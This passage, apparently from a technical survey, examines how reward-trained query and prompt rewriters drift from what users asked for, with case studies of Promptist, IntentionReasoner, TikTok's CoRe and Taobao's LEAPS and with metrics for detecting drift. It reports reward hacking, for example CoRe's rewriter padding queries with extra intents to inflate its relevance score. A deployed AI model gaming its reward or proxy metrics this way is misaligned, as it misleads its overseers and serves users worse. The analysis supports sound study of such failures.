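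*RLPrompt* (2022) describes a more extreme case of odd wording. It trains a small network to write prompts for whole tasks, such as classifying text, by trying combinations of words and measuring how well a language model performs with them. The most effective prompts tend to be gibberish, but they also work with other language models, which suggests that they depend on something the models share and not just on one model's quirks. A classifier's users never see its prompt, so gibberish doesn't harm them as long as the classifications are right.

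*PRewrite* (2024) trains a language model to improve an instruction that a person wrote. The reward measures how closely the task's output matches the correct output. If the instruction asks for the sentiment of film reviews, a rewrite that asks for their genre will score very low. The reward discourages drift from the task as the labelled examples define it, which could still differ from what the person had in mind.

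### Rewriting requests to chatbots

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so developers turn to people's preferences. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, used preferences to create examples of good rewrites:

1. They collected about 14,000 prompts, each with a response that people or an AI had preferred and one that they had rejected.
2. ChatGPT compared the two responses and rewrote the prompt to ask for whatever made the preferred one better.
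3. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate these rewrites.

This method uses no reward during training, so the rewriter cannot learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes. The preferences also concern responses to the original prompts, so the training examples reflect what people asked for. But the rewriter learns what people tend to like and adds it to the requests of users who may want something else. If evaluators usually prefer thorough answers, the rewriter will learn to ask for thoroughness, and a user who wanted a quick yes or no about a contract clause would get a long answer.

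With GPT-4 as the judge, responses to the rewritten prompts won against responses to the originals more often than they lost, by an average of 22.0 percentage points when gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the responses and 10.1 points when GPT-4 did. Cheng and colleagues report especially large gains on open-ended questions, where they say the rewrites make responses more comprehensive. Win rates alone don't show whether a response serves the request better or is merely fuller.

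*IntentionReasoner* uses a reward model during training and specifies exactly what that model receives. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IntentionReasoner*, trained a safety filter that sorts queries into four levels of harmfulness and rewrites all but the most harmful. Let x be the original query, x′ the rewrite, y′ the response to the rewrite, and R the reward model's score. The part of the reward for usefulness is

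R(x, y′) for the two harmless levels, and

0.5 × R(x, y′) + 0.5 × R(x′, y′) for borderline harmful queries.

For harmless queries, the reward model judges the response as an answer to what the user typed, as in the first row of the contract table. For borderline harmful queries, half the score depends on the rewrite. This makes sense because the rewriter is supposed to remove the harmful part of the request, and a response without that part might score badly against the original. But the mixed score also rewards departures from the original query that safety doesn't require. With the contract scores, the general answer would get 0.6 and the Ohio answer 0.7. If the general answer scored above 0.5 against the original question, it would get the higher mixed score.

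Shen and colleagues then rescale the usefulness scores within each group of attempts so that the best attempt gets 1 and the worst gets 0, even if every attempt has drifted. They also remove the KL penalty to encourage exploration, so only the rewards can keep rewrites close to the request.

The reward model gives higher scores to long responses, so Shen and colleagues added a separate reward for short ones and penalized rewrites that grew past a limit. A query of up to 20 tokens could triple in length without penalty, while one of 200 or more could grow by half. They also left out queries that none of the rewrites had improved, because too many of these led the rewriter to copy the user's text to "hack" the reward.

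### Attractive pictures and a relevance score

Image-prompt rewriters show more clearly what happens when a reward pays for something besides fidelity. Promptist, the rewriter described in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, has the reward discussed earlier, which adds an aesthetic score to a capped measure of similarity between the picture and the user's prompt. Its developers started with GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters. They first trained it to imitate prompts that experienced users had written, then used PPO to raise the reward. They measured both parts of the reward on prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' requests:

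| Source of the prompt | Aesthetic score | Similarity to the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| User's own words | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Experienced user's version | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Rewriter after imitation | 6.15 | 0.25 |
| Rewriter after reward training | 6.26 | 0.26 |

Similarity fell when the model learned to imitate people, before any training on the reward. Reward training then improved the pictures' looks without a further loss of similarity, but it may not have restored any. In a separate comparison on DiffusionDB prompts, reward training raised the total reward by 0.07 and the aesthetic score by 0.11. If the two comparisons used the same prompts, the similarity part of the reward fell slightly, and the rise in similarity from 0.25 to 0.26 is mostly due to rounding.

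These scores are averages of a coarse measure. A painting of a rabbit in a space suit might score lower than a photograph of one, even though both show what the user asked for, and a picture that leaves out one of five objects might lose very little. Three people also ranked the pictures, but by preference rather than by whether they showed what the user had requested.

The researchers noticed one kind of drift during training. Very long rewrites sometimes produced attractive but misleading pictures, especially when the user's prompt was short. To keep the rewriter from exploring only long prompts, they varied the maximum length at random between 15 and 75 tokens.

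Their examples also show a less obvious kind of drift. The model added terms including "digital painting" and "concept art" to the prompt "The roof is wet from the rain". In the imitation stage, it had learned from a website where most prompts asked for artwork, and the researchers acknowledge that this pushes results away from realistic photographs. The user's sentence doesn't rule out a painting, but a user who wanted a photograph would have to notice the change and ask again.

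Reward training seems to have made such additions more uniform. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, observed that Promptist adds similar endings to very different prompts. They wrote a simple rule that adds Promptist's most common endings to any prompt, and on prompts of about five words this rule scored higher on the reward than Promptist. They also trained rewriters using ImageReward, a model of human preferences between pictures, as the reward. The average distance between 16 rewrites of the same prompt was 0.14 after imitation and 0.02 after training with Promptist's method.

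This narrowing was not inevitable with the same reward. Yun and colleagues' own method, PAG, tries to sample rewrites from the distribution that exactly maximizes reward under a KL penalty. With ImageReward, its rewrites had an average distance of 0.29 and a reward of 0.83, compared with a reward of 0.70 for Promptist's method. PAG captures more of that distribution's variety by adding adjectives and details throughout the prompt as well as at the end, which also gives it more opportunities to change what the user asked for.

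Other image rewriters use slightly different rewards to tie the picture to the request. *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) keeps the user's text and adds to it. Its reward has an uncapped aesthetic term and two capped terms that compare the picture with the original prompt, one from CLIP and one from PickScore, another model of human preferences. In *PRISM* (2026), the scorer receives the original prompt, the rewrite and the picture, and gives separate scores for meaning, aesthetics and preference. Having both texts could help a scorer detect a missing object, but a persuasive rewrite could also influence its scores.

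| System | What the scorer sees | Fidelity term or other anchor | Check for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck and colleagues | Answer and correct answer | Correct answer to the original clue | Examples and word statistics, no drift rate |
| *PRewrite* | Task output and correct output | Correct output | Task accuracy, an indirect check |
| *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* | No scorer in training; ChatGPT sees the original prompt and two responses | Preferences between responses to the original | Win rates, an indirect check |
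| *IntentionReasoner* | Response and original query, plus the rewrite for borderline harmful queries | Score against the original query | GPT-4o's ratings of 200 borderline rewrites for quality |
| Promptist | Picture and original prompt | Capped CLIP similarity | Average similarity; a later study counted drift |
| PAG | Picture and original prompt | Capped CLIP similarity | Reward and variety; a later study counted drift |
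| *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing* | Picture and original prompt | Capped CLIP and PickScore terms | The reward's own similarity terms |
| *PRISM* | Picture, original prompt and rewrite | Score for meaning | The scorer's own score for meaning |

The reward in every row has some connection to the original request. The clearest example of a reward without one is still *SCOPE*, whose evaluator compares the picture with the rewrite. The most useful comparison would be to train one rewriter with and without its fidelity term and count the drifted rewrites from each, but none of these experiments does this.

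### A count of drifted image prompts

*Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, the later study that counted drift, tested the published versions of Promptist and PAG against seven methods that use a language model without training it. Each of the seven has GPT-5.6 Luna write up to 160 versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the best score. A different language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then compared each final prompt with the original, using the rubric introduced earlier, which allows compatible additions.

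On 64 short, simple prompts, the judge found little drift. The highest rates were 4.7% for Promptist, in the relations between objects, and 6.3% for PAG, in their attributes. The results were very different on 64 detailed prompts that the image generator had handled badly in their original wording:

| What changed | Promptist | PAG | Untrained methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 15.6% | 37.5% | 0–1.6% |
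| Attribute | 14.1% | 35.9% | 0–1.6% |
| Relation | 12.5% | 31.3% | 0–3.1% |
| Style | 7.8% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Number | 7.8% | 10.9% | 0–1.6% |

At least 10 of Promptist's 64 rewrites and 24 of PAG's lost or contradicted something the user had stated. The true totals are probably higher, since different rewrites may have drifted in different ways. The researchers also read some of the prompts and agreed with the judge about Promptist.

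Promptist and PAG both learned from a reward that scores the image against the original prompt, so this kind of reward does not prevent drift. The difference between them is consistent with how they edit prompts, since Promptist mostly keeps the request and adds text at the end, while PAG changes more of the wording.

These figures do not show that reward training caused the drift. Promptist and PAG both use GPT-2, which is far weaker than GPT-5.6 Luna and could easily lose parts of a detailed prompt. The untrained methods also had explicit instructions to preserve meaning. A fairer test would be to count drift in the same GPT-2 model after imitation but before reward training. Similarity had already fallen at that stage on DiffusionDB prompts, so imitation may have caused much of the drift.

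The way the researchers chose the final prompts may also hide some drift. Promptist and PAG each wrote 16 versions of a prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. For the detailed prompts, the score came from yes-or-no questions about the picture, based on the original prompt, such as whether a particular object was present. This selection favours faithful pictures, so a typical rewrite may have drifted more often than the chosen one. The average score rose from 0.475 with the users' own words to 0.552 with Promptist's chosen prompts and 0.508 with PAG's. Choosing the best of 160 simple paraphrases by GPT-5.6 Luna gave 0.617.

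The untrained methods show that a rewriter can search hard for a high score without contradicting the user. RATTPO, the method the paper introduces, infers from the scores of earlier prompts what raises the score, then writes new prompts accordingly. Over 20 rounds, it raised the ImageReward score on the short prompts from 0.813 to 1.191, and the judge found no drift. A capable model with a clear instruction and an anchored score can apparently find many improvements that leave the request intact.

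The rubric is lenient toward such methods, though. RATTPO turned "A car drives on a road" into a prompt for a classic cream-coloured car on a sunlit Mediterranean road with olive trees and lavender fields. Every detail is compatible with the original sentence, but the picture would be wrong for someone who wanted an ordinary car in city traffic, and the judge could not detect that mismatch.

### Limits on how far a rewrite can go

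Some recent papers treat drift as a known risk. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) warns that many image-prompt rewriters write too much and add redundant or invented details that drift from the user's intent. It proposes that a good rewriter should never do worse than leaving the prompt unchanged. *POaaS* (2026), which improves prompts for small on-device language models, leaves good prompts alone, caps the length of a rewrite, and rejects any edit that moves too far from the user's wording.

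The limit on wording can give the wrong result, as the contract question shows. Suppose the system measured similarity as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. (*POaaS* combines several measures of this kind.) "Is this contract clause enforceable?" keeps five of the original seven words and has a similarity of 0.71, although it omits Ohio. "Would an Ohio court uphold this non-compete agreement?" preserves the meaning if the clause is a non-compete, but its similarity is only 0.15. A minimum similarity set between 0.15 and 0.71 would therefore accept the drifted rewrite and reject the faithful one.

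Several other systems rely on a judge or a combined score. *POET* (2025) trains an image-prompt rewriter with repeated rounds of DPO, using a multimodal language model to choose between pictures on several criteria. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) uses GRPO with an evaluator called AlignEvaluator, and its framework for judging pictures includes detailed checks of whether the image matches the text, such as whether it shows the right material or the right words on a poster. Checks this specific could catch a missing object that an overall similarity score would not reveal, provided they use the user's own text. If the requirements came from the rewrite, the evaluator would not check for anything the rewriter had left out.

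*Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) adds up scores for aesthetics, PickScore and relevance to choose examples for DPO. With a plain sum, a gain in attractiveness can make up for a loss of relevance, however low the relevance already is.

Evaluations can also miss drift if they don't compare the output with the original request. *VisualPrompter* (2025) tests several rewriters by computing the CLIP similarity between each picture and the rewritten prompt. Its own prompts score highest with every image generator it tests, which shows that the generators can follow them. But, as with *SCOPE*'s evaluator, a rewrite that drops part of the request can still score very well.

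The same problem affects the rule that a rewrite should do no worse than the original. A developer could enforce it by generating a response from each prompt and keeping the rewrite only if its response scored higher, which would take roughly twice the compute for generation. With the contract scores, judging both answers against the original question would rule out the general answer, but judging each answer against the prompt that produced it would favor the general answer and record it as an improvement.

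## Observations of rewriters in live search

The training experiments mostly compared models on fixed sets of logs. A company that uses a rewriter in live search can keep retraining it, so a small flaw in the reward can affect people's queries for months. TikTok's rewriter, CoRe, is unusually well documented publicly. Its developers retrained it weekly for more than five months, and *CoRe* also describes a pilot in which the model learned to exploit its reward.

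### How CoRe's reward works

CoRe rewrites searches that people make just after watching a video in their feed. A language model with 7 billion parameters receives the query and the last video the person watched, and writes up to 30 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nobody supplies a correct rewrite for it to copy. The developers instead measure how well each rewrite matches three groups of videos:

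- clicked videos, which had a high click rate in recent search logs
- skipped videos, which appeared in results but which people mostly ignored
- five random videos from the whole collection

TikTok's live relevance model scores the match between a rewrite and a video from 0 to 1. Let C, S and R be the average scores for clicked, skipped and random videos. Videos with higher click rates count for more in C, and videos that people ignored more often count for more in S. The basic reward is

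(C^1.1 / S) × (C / R)^0.05,

limited to the range from 0.05 to 20. Suppose someone watches a video about a marathon and then types "shoes". If the typed query scores 0.5 for clicked videos, 0.5 for skipped ones and 0.05 for random ones, its reward is 1.05. "Marathon running shoes" might score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, which gives a reward of 2.15.

This reward does not measure how close the rewrite is to the typed query. The only link between them is the set of videos people clicked, so the reward ties the rewrite to the query about as loosely as the viewing reward that made WeFair's rewriter worse. If people who type "shoes" often click a celebrity's comedy clip, a rewrite that matches the clip gets a higher reward. Dividing by S gives some protection, because a rewrite that matches every video equally well gets little reward.

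For each query, the model writes 30 rewrites, and the developers pair the two highest-reward rewrites with the two lowest. They train the model on these pairs using DPO, with two extra terms that stop good rewrites from becoming less probable. If the original query beats all 30 rewrites by a set margin, they use it as the preferred output, which teaches the model to stay close to some queries. The first training run used about 2.4 million examples in four rounds. By CoRe's own reward, the rewrite beat the original query in 50.5% of test cases after the first round and 58.9% after the fourth, so rewriting still brought no improvement in about four cases out of ten.

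### Longer rewrites and a rising reward

During the pilot, the developers also tracked the length of the rewrites and the share that reached the 30-token cap, neither of which was included in the reward at that time. Average length rose slowly from week to week and the share at the cap rose sharply, while the reward measures kept improving.

The model had learned to append clauses that named several possible intents, and the developers found two causes. TikTok's relevance model slightly favours texts that share words with a video, and clicked videos typically cover more intents than skipped ones from the same session. The extra words therefore raised C and left S almost unchanged. In the "shoes" example, adding "trail shoes" and "gym trainers" might raise C from 0.60 to 0.66, which would lift the reward from 2.15 to 2.40.

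The cap hid the other problem, which was verbosity. The relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens of a rewrite, as it does in live search, so the reward did not discourage the model from writing steadily longer rewrites. The extra text did no direct harm to users because the search engine never received it.

The developers responded by multiplying the reward by

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^cut,

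where L is the length in tokens and "cut" is 1 if the rewrite hit the cap and 0 otherwise. The penalty is small. A rewrite that hits the cap at 30 tokens loses 2.9% of its reward, and one that ends within 25 tokens loses nothing. To test it, they trained two models on the same week of data, with and without the penalty, and evaluated both on the following week.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
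|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites cut off at the cap | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Match with clicked videos (C) | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Clicked match relative to random (C / R) | 11.38 | 11.83 |

The penalty clearly made rewrites shorter, though more than a third still hit the cap. The 1.3% rise in the full reward is less informative than it looks, because *CoRe* includes the penalty in that measure. The penalty lowered the reward by about 2.4% on average for the model trained without it and about 1.1% for the other, a difference that would account for nearly all of the rise.

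The other two measures don't include the penalty, and they rose by 5% and 4%. This is a little surprising, because if naming extra intents had been inflating C, discouraging it should have lowered C. Perhaps shorter rewrites made better use of their words, or two training runs simply differ by about this much. Either way, TikTok was able to shorten the rewrites without any sign of lower relevance.

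### Whether hedging counts as drift

Whether a rewrite that names several intents counts as drift depends on how clear the user's query was. If someone types "shoes" but wants running shoes, the rewrite "marathon running shoes, trail shoes, gym trainers" is closer to that need than the typed query, although it is less focused than "marathon running shoes" alone. But if the user had typed "marathon running shoes", the same rewrite would be drift, because it would steer the search towards things they didn't want.

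*CoRe* does not report how many hedged rewrites were of each kind, so the incident is strong evidence of reward hacking in a real search system but weaker evidence of drift. It fits the prediction that rewrites change in whatever direction raises the score. Several other rewards favoured narrowing a query to one popular reading, while a relevance model that gave higher scores for shared words favoured the opposite. The penalty applies only to length and does not change how the model scores shared words, so a 20-token hedge still goes unpenalized.

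### The weekly promotion gate

Each week, TikTok starts from the current model, trains a candidate on a new week of logs, and tests both models on the following week's logs. The candidate replaces the current model only if it passes an automatic check of seven measures. All three reward measures in the table above must improve, and four others must stay within set limits: average length, the share of rewrites cut off, how evenly the model spreads its probability over the ten most likely next tokens, and how low a probability the model assigns to its own text.

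Over the five months, 16 of 20 candidates passed. One failed because its main reward fell. The other three failed only on measures outside the reward, and the developers write that a check based on the reward alone would have promoted them. These three cases were milder than the pilot incident, because the reward measures stayed roughly flat while at least one of the other measures moved, and the next week's candidate did not show the same problem. They look more like chance variation between training runs than a model learning to exploit the reward. Rejecting such candidates still seems worthwhile, since each rejection causes only a week's delay.

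None of the seven measures compares a rewrite with the user's query. A short, fluent rewrite about the wrong subject would pass all of them if it matched the clicked videos well. This is harder to detect because the logs come from a search engine that already uses the rewriter. If CoRe repeatedly raises cooking videos in the results for an ambiguous query, those videos get more of the clicks, and the next week's training uses those clicks as evidence of what people want.

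The reward can also change without any change to the rewriter. When TikTok upgraded its relevance model in early March, the candidate's lead over the current model in the main reward jumped by about 0.07, and its clicked-to-random ratio fell about 0.6 behind the current model's. Both gaps returned to their usual range after later candidates trained on the new scores. If an upgrade introduced a new bias, the rewriter would also pick it up by training on those scores.

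### Adding to the original signal or replacing it

CoRe keeps the original query's signal and adds one from the rewrite when the search engine retrieves candidate videos, ranks them roughly, and ranks them again more carefully. This resembles merging results from the original and expanded queries in classical search. If the rewriter fails or has no rewrite ready, the ranking uses the original query alone.

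The developers also tried letting the rewrite's signal replace the original one in the final ranking. Average engagement rose on some of their main measures, but more unsafe content got through, because the rewriter guessed at intents that the original ranking would have filtered. Results were also irrelevant more often when the rewriter guessed the intent wrong. *CoRe* gives no figures for either failure, but the comparison shows that a live rewriter can raise average engagement while serving some people worse.

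Keeping the original signal limits such failures without ruling them out. TikTok multiplies a video's score for the typed query by its score for the rewrite. Suppose the right video scores 0.8 for the typed query and 0.3 for a mistaken rewrite, while a wrong video scores 0.2 and 0.9. Ranking by the rewrite alone puts the wrong video first, but multiplying the scores puts the right one first, by 0.24 to 0.18. If the right video scores only 0.1 for the rewrite, its product falls to 0.08 and the wrong video ranks first. The developers argue that adding the rewriter is, in the limit, never worse than leaving it out. That holds when the rewriter produces nothing, but a confident mistake still changes the ranking.

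### What a fall in changed queries shows

TikTok launched CoRe in two steps, first in the final ranking and then in the earlier stages, and tested each step with 10% to 30% of users in each group. Both launches significantly reduced the rate at which people changed their queries after a search that CoRe had rewritten. Clicks and average relevance rose, and people who compared results side by side preferred the new ones. *CoRe* does not report the size of any of these effects.

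*SERM* (2026), which describes a relevance model for another large search platform, defines the query-change rate as the share of cases in which people rephrase a query, or type a new one for the same need, because the first search disappointed them. This measure has an advantage over relevance labels and language-model judges because it is based on the behavior of the person who had the need. For example, someone who wants to watch people eat crepe cake but gets recipes will often type a second query. If CoRe had frequently caused drift that people noticed and tried to correct, the rate should have gone up.

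*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012) analyses an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue rose by more than 30%. People searched again because the first results were bad, so a fall in repeated searching is usually a good sign. Revenue was a misleading measure of search quality here, because it rose when the results got worse.

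CoRe's developers call the fall in the rate of changed queries direct evidence that results moved towards what users wanted on the first attempt. However, the rate is a net figure and counts only people who try again. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 searches used to end in a changed query. A new rewriter helps 12 of those users, who now stop after one search, but it drifts on 20 other searches that would have gone well. Of the 20 users affected, six type another query, eight watch the substitute, and six leave. The total falls from 200 to 194, a drop of 3%, even though drift spoiled 20 searches and the rewriter rescued only 12. If all 20 had typed another query, the total would have risen to 208.

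People who watch the substitute also raise engagement, so the two measures companies most often report can miss the same failures. In *Beyond Clicks*, Awadallah, Shi and colleagues point out that people may be dissatisfied after clicking or satisfied without clicking. They studied whether the similarity between two successive queries, and the time between them, help distinguish these cases. Both signals require a second query, so they can't be measured for someone who leaves after the first.

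WeWrite reduced retyped queries in the live test by Cheng and colleagues, but the versions that Ren and colleagues rebuilt drifted on more than one in eight of the queries that needed a rewrite. The two results come from different versions and different samples of queries. The live system also removes videos that don't fit the original query, so users probably saw less drift than the rewrites contained. Still, a rewriter can evidently drift fairly often and lower the rate of retyping. WeFair, the more faithful of the two rewriters, lowered the rate further, so the measure can still favour faithful rewriting.

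Some companies also use measures that would catch some of what query changes miss. SERM also tracked complaints and whether people came back within 14 days. Each group had about 70 million users, enough to detect a 0.08% fall in changed queries and a 0.04% rise in people returning. If a rewriter made people give up on search, return visits should eventually fall, but people who happily accept substitutes would keep coming back.

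### LEAPS and checks against the user's own words

The evidence on fidelity is stronger for Taobao's shopping assistant. *LEAPS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long requests, such as one for a men's linen blazer for a beach wedding, priced between 500 and 800 yuan, with no solid black and no large patterns. One model writes several shorter searches, and a second model, the verifier, checks every product those searches return against the original request.

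The rewriter's reward is the number of different products that the verifier accepts, divided by a budget of 100. This reward is anchored to the request, so a search for cheap blazers of any material may return many products, but only those that fit the request count. The developers trained the verifier first and froze it, so the two models could not adapt to each other during training.

A rewriter could still learn to find products that the verifier wrongly accepts. To test for this, Wang and colleagues compared the verifier's decisions on 5,000 query-product pairs with those of human annotators, who agreed about 95% of the time, and somewhat less often on the most complicated requests. They also retrained the rewriter on 1,000 queries using human labels instead of the verifier's. F1, which here combines the precision and recall of the top 20 products, was 0.82 with human labels and 0.81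 with the verifier's. Few developers of rewriters have run a check like this. However, the scores appear to be for the complete system, in which the verifier would remove many off-topic products before scoring.

| Version of LEAPS | Precision, top 20 | Recall, top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao's ordinary search | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Rewriter only | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Verifier only | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Both, without reinforcement learning | 0.73 | 0.72 |
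| Both, with reinforcement learning | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Without the verifier, more than half of the top products were irrelevant, partly because the rewriter is designed to drop requirements that might leave the search with no results, such as "quiet" in a request for a quiet portable air conditioner. The verifier still has the full request and can reject noisy air conditioners. Reinforcement learning raised both precision and recall, as the theory predicts for a well-anchored reward.

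In a month-long live test, the click rate rose from 9.4% to 11.9% and clicks per session rose from 0.82 to 1.18. The company also audited 200 random conversations with several requirements. Every product on the first page met the full request in 84% of them, compared with 41% under the old system. The audit is more useful than the click data for assessing drift because it directly checks results against what people asked for, at least as far as they put it into words. The gains can't be attributed to the rewriter alone, because the old system had no verifier either.

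### Other deployed rewriters that report relevance

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, uses a rewriter for rare queries that people often have to retype. Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CardRewriter*, give the example of a user who types "Coca-Cola" by mistake when looking for a series by a creator called Coco-Cola. An ordinary language model added "creative ad", which sent the search to soft-drink commercials. CardRewriter first summarises related videos from the platform, and the summary helps it recognise the creator.

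Gong and colleagues compared three rewards for training a query rewriter for video search. With a reward for relevance to the query, rewrites stayed faithful but found few new videos. With a reward from a model of the search system's preferences, they found many more but often drifted from the user's intent. The third reward combined the two, and they report that it gave a good balance, but its formula heavily favors the system score. The reward equals the system score whenever that score is above zero, and a relevant rewrite receives 0.1 only when the system score is exactly zero.

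Their results by training stage still give no sign that reinforcement learning with the combined reward increased drift on average. A language-model judge accepted 84.7% of rewrites after supervised training and 85.7% after reinforcement learning, while the share of searches that found a video the user had wanted rose from 66.2% to 76.0%. The 85.7% is not a clean measure of fidelity, because the judge also considered whether the rewrite used the summary, and the same model had helped select the training data.

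Reports from other companies vary widely in what they cover. Dai and colleagues' live test of JD.com's rewriter measured clicks, purchases and the value of each visitor, but not relevance. The first live test in *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) counted how often people went on to play a game for more than a minimum time. *AGR* (2026) studies a retrieval system with no separate rewriter, but it combines three kinds of live evidence that would also suit rewriters.

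| System | Changed queries | Engagement or use | Relevance or fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRe | Fell, size not given | Clicks rose, size not given | People preferred the new results side by side |
| LEAPS | Not reported | Clicks per session from 0.82 to 1.18 | First page fully met the request in 84% of audited cases, against 41% |
| CardRewriter, affected searches | −2.63% | Click rate +3.73% | Judge accepted 85.7% of rewrites before launch |
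| JD.com's rewriter | Not reported | Click rate +0.082% | Relevance score fell from 72.32 to 69.65 before launch |
| Roblox's rewriter | Not reported | Qualifying plays per user +0.34% | Not measured in the live test |
| AGR | −0.69% | Share of users who search +0.06% | Searches with strongly relevant top results +0.205% |

CardRewriter's percentages apply to the roughly 16% of searches it affected. Across all of Kuaishou's traffic, the rate at which users reformulated their queries fell by only 0.23%. A live test is therefore more informative when it reports separate results for the queries the rewriter changed most.

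## Measurements that reveal drift

Developers can't observe a user's need directly, so every measurement of drift compares the rewrite with a substitute, such as relevance labels, the original query's results or a judge's reading of the user's recent searches. Each measurement misses any drift that its substitute doesn't capture.

### Gains and losses for each query

A developer with relevance labels can search with both the user's query and the rewrite, score the two sets of results, and record the difference for each query. The robustness index summarizes the differences as

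(queries that improved − queries that got worse) / all queries.

It ignores the size of each change. A measure called URisk takes size into account and gives losses extra weight:

URisk = (total gains − (1 + α) × total losses) / number of queries.

Losses are positive numbers here, and α sets their extra weight. At α = 0, URisk is the ordinary average change. TRisk divides URisk by its standard error, so a value below −2 indicates a significant risk and a value above 2 indicates a significant benefit.

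Suppose ten queries each score 0.50 without rewriting. Rewriting raises seven of them to 0.65 and lowers the other three to 0.25.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average change | +0.03 |
| Robustness index | +0.40 |
| URisk, α = 1 | −0.045 |
| URisk, α = 5 | −0.345 |
| TRisk, α = 1 | −0.45 |

The average and the robustness index both look good, although three queries lost half their score. URisk is negative whenever α is above 0.4. TRisk is not significant because ten queries are too few, but the same pattern across 200 queries would give about −2.1. *Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (Dinçer et al., 2014) shows that TRisk is a linear transformation of the paired t-test statistic. The paper also uses TRisk to find the individual topics that create a significant risk, and a developer could use this to decide which rewrites to read first.

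NIST's *Web Track, Risk-sensitive Task results* include a ranking system from the University of Glasgow whose average NDCG@20 over 50 topics was 0.0150 higher than a baseline's, but whose URisk at α = 5 was −0.2419. These figures imply that gains averaged 0.066 per topic and losses averaged 0.051, so losses cancelled 77% of the gains. Against a second baseline, they cancelled 58%. The system's developers had trained it with an objective that penalized such losses.

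Training of this kind can still help. In *Robust Ranking Models via Risk-Sensitive Optimization*, Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson (2012) trained ranking models to balance average quality against losses on individual queries. This significantly reduced the worst failures and kept average quality close to that of the best models of the time.

The choice of α is largely arbitrary. In *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk*, Benham, Moffat and Culpepper found values from 1 to 20 in ten papers. They suggest 1 as a reference point, because research on money suggests people feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. They also object that URisk weights small losses at the same rate as large ones, although users rarely notice small changes. With the curve they propose instead, the three losses in the example outweigh the seven gains by 3.4 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 for URisk at α = 1.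 In their test on eight search systems, however, the curve rarely changed the comparisons.

Per-query results can reverse a conclusion based on averages. In *Route Me If You Can*, Le, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) compared methods for choosing among ten rewrites and the original query. On TREC web queries with BM25, a language-model judge had a higher average NDCG@10 than a neural predictor, 0.588 against 0.570. But the judge's choices improved 70.1% of queries and hurt 19.0%, while the predictor's improved 74.1% and hurt 16.3%. The predictor therefore had the higher robustness index, 0.58 against 0.51.

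These measures detect drift only if it lowers the labelled score, so they miss a rewrite that keeps the labelled meaning of "python" and drops the other. They also depend on the baseline. *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues, 2014) used a standard baseline that already included pseudo-relevance feedback, with 20 added terms and a weight of 0.60 on the original query. A system that drifted in the same way as that baseline would show no loss against it. Detecting drift from the user's query requires using the unmodified query as the baseline.

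### Comparing result lists without labels

Without labels, a developer can measure how far a rewrite changes the results. Collins-Thompson and Bennett compare the topics of two result lists with

Δ = ½ × Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the average probabilities that documents in each list belong to topic i. If the original results are 70% cooking and 10% computer hardware, and the rewrite's are 20% cooking and 60% hardware, with nothing else changed, Δ is 0.5.

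This comparison correlated modestly but fairly steadily with the size of expansion's effect on the two web collections described earlier. Comparing the topics of the query's words with those of its first results was less dependable, with a correlation of 0.322 on one collection and 0.048 on the other. Topic comparisons also miss changes of task within a topic. Videos of people eating crepe cake and videos about making it could both count as cooking, so Δ might be close to zero even if the user wanted one kind and got the other.

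The clarity score compares one result list with the whole collection:

clarity = Σ P(w | results) × log₂[P(w | results) / P(w | collection)],

summing over words w. Results with a distinctive vocabulary score highly. Collins-Thompson and Bennett calculated clarity before and after expansion and used both values to predict average precision. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.147 on one collection, compared with 0.198 for always guessing the mean. On the other it was 0.163 against 0.175, which is only a small improvement.

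### Query performance prediction

Clarity is an early example of query performance prediction, which estimates how good a search's results are without relevance labels. Anna Shtok and colleagues proposed another predictor, normalized query commitment (NQC), as an estimate of drift in the result list. It is

NQC = standard deviation of the top documents' scores / score of the whole collection,

where the denominator treats the collection as one long document. Suppose one query's top five documents score 14, 11, 9, 8 and 8, and another's score 11, 10, 10, 10 and 9. With a collection score of 5 for both, NQC is 0.46 for the first query and 0.13 for the second. The first should have better results, because some of its documents stand out from the rest.

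In *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction*, Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025) tested such predictors on older and neural rankers. They describe a small spread as the good sign for NQC, the opposite of Shtok's reading, but their correlations are mostly positive, which supports Shtok. The table shows how NQC and query feedback correlate with NDCG. Query feedback expands the query using its results, then measures how much the new results overlap with the original ones. SPLADE is a neural model that adds related words to queries and documents.

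| Collection and ranker | NQC | Query feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ROBUST, BM25 | 0.354 | 0.394 |
| ROBUST, SPLADE | 0.295 | 0.436 |
| ROBUST, ColBERT | 0.163 | 0.225 |
| MS MARCO, BM25 | −0.010 | 0.146 |
| MS MARCO, SPLADE | 0.212 | 0.418 |

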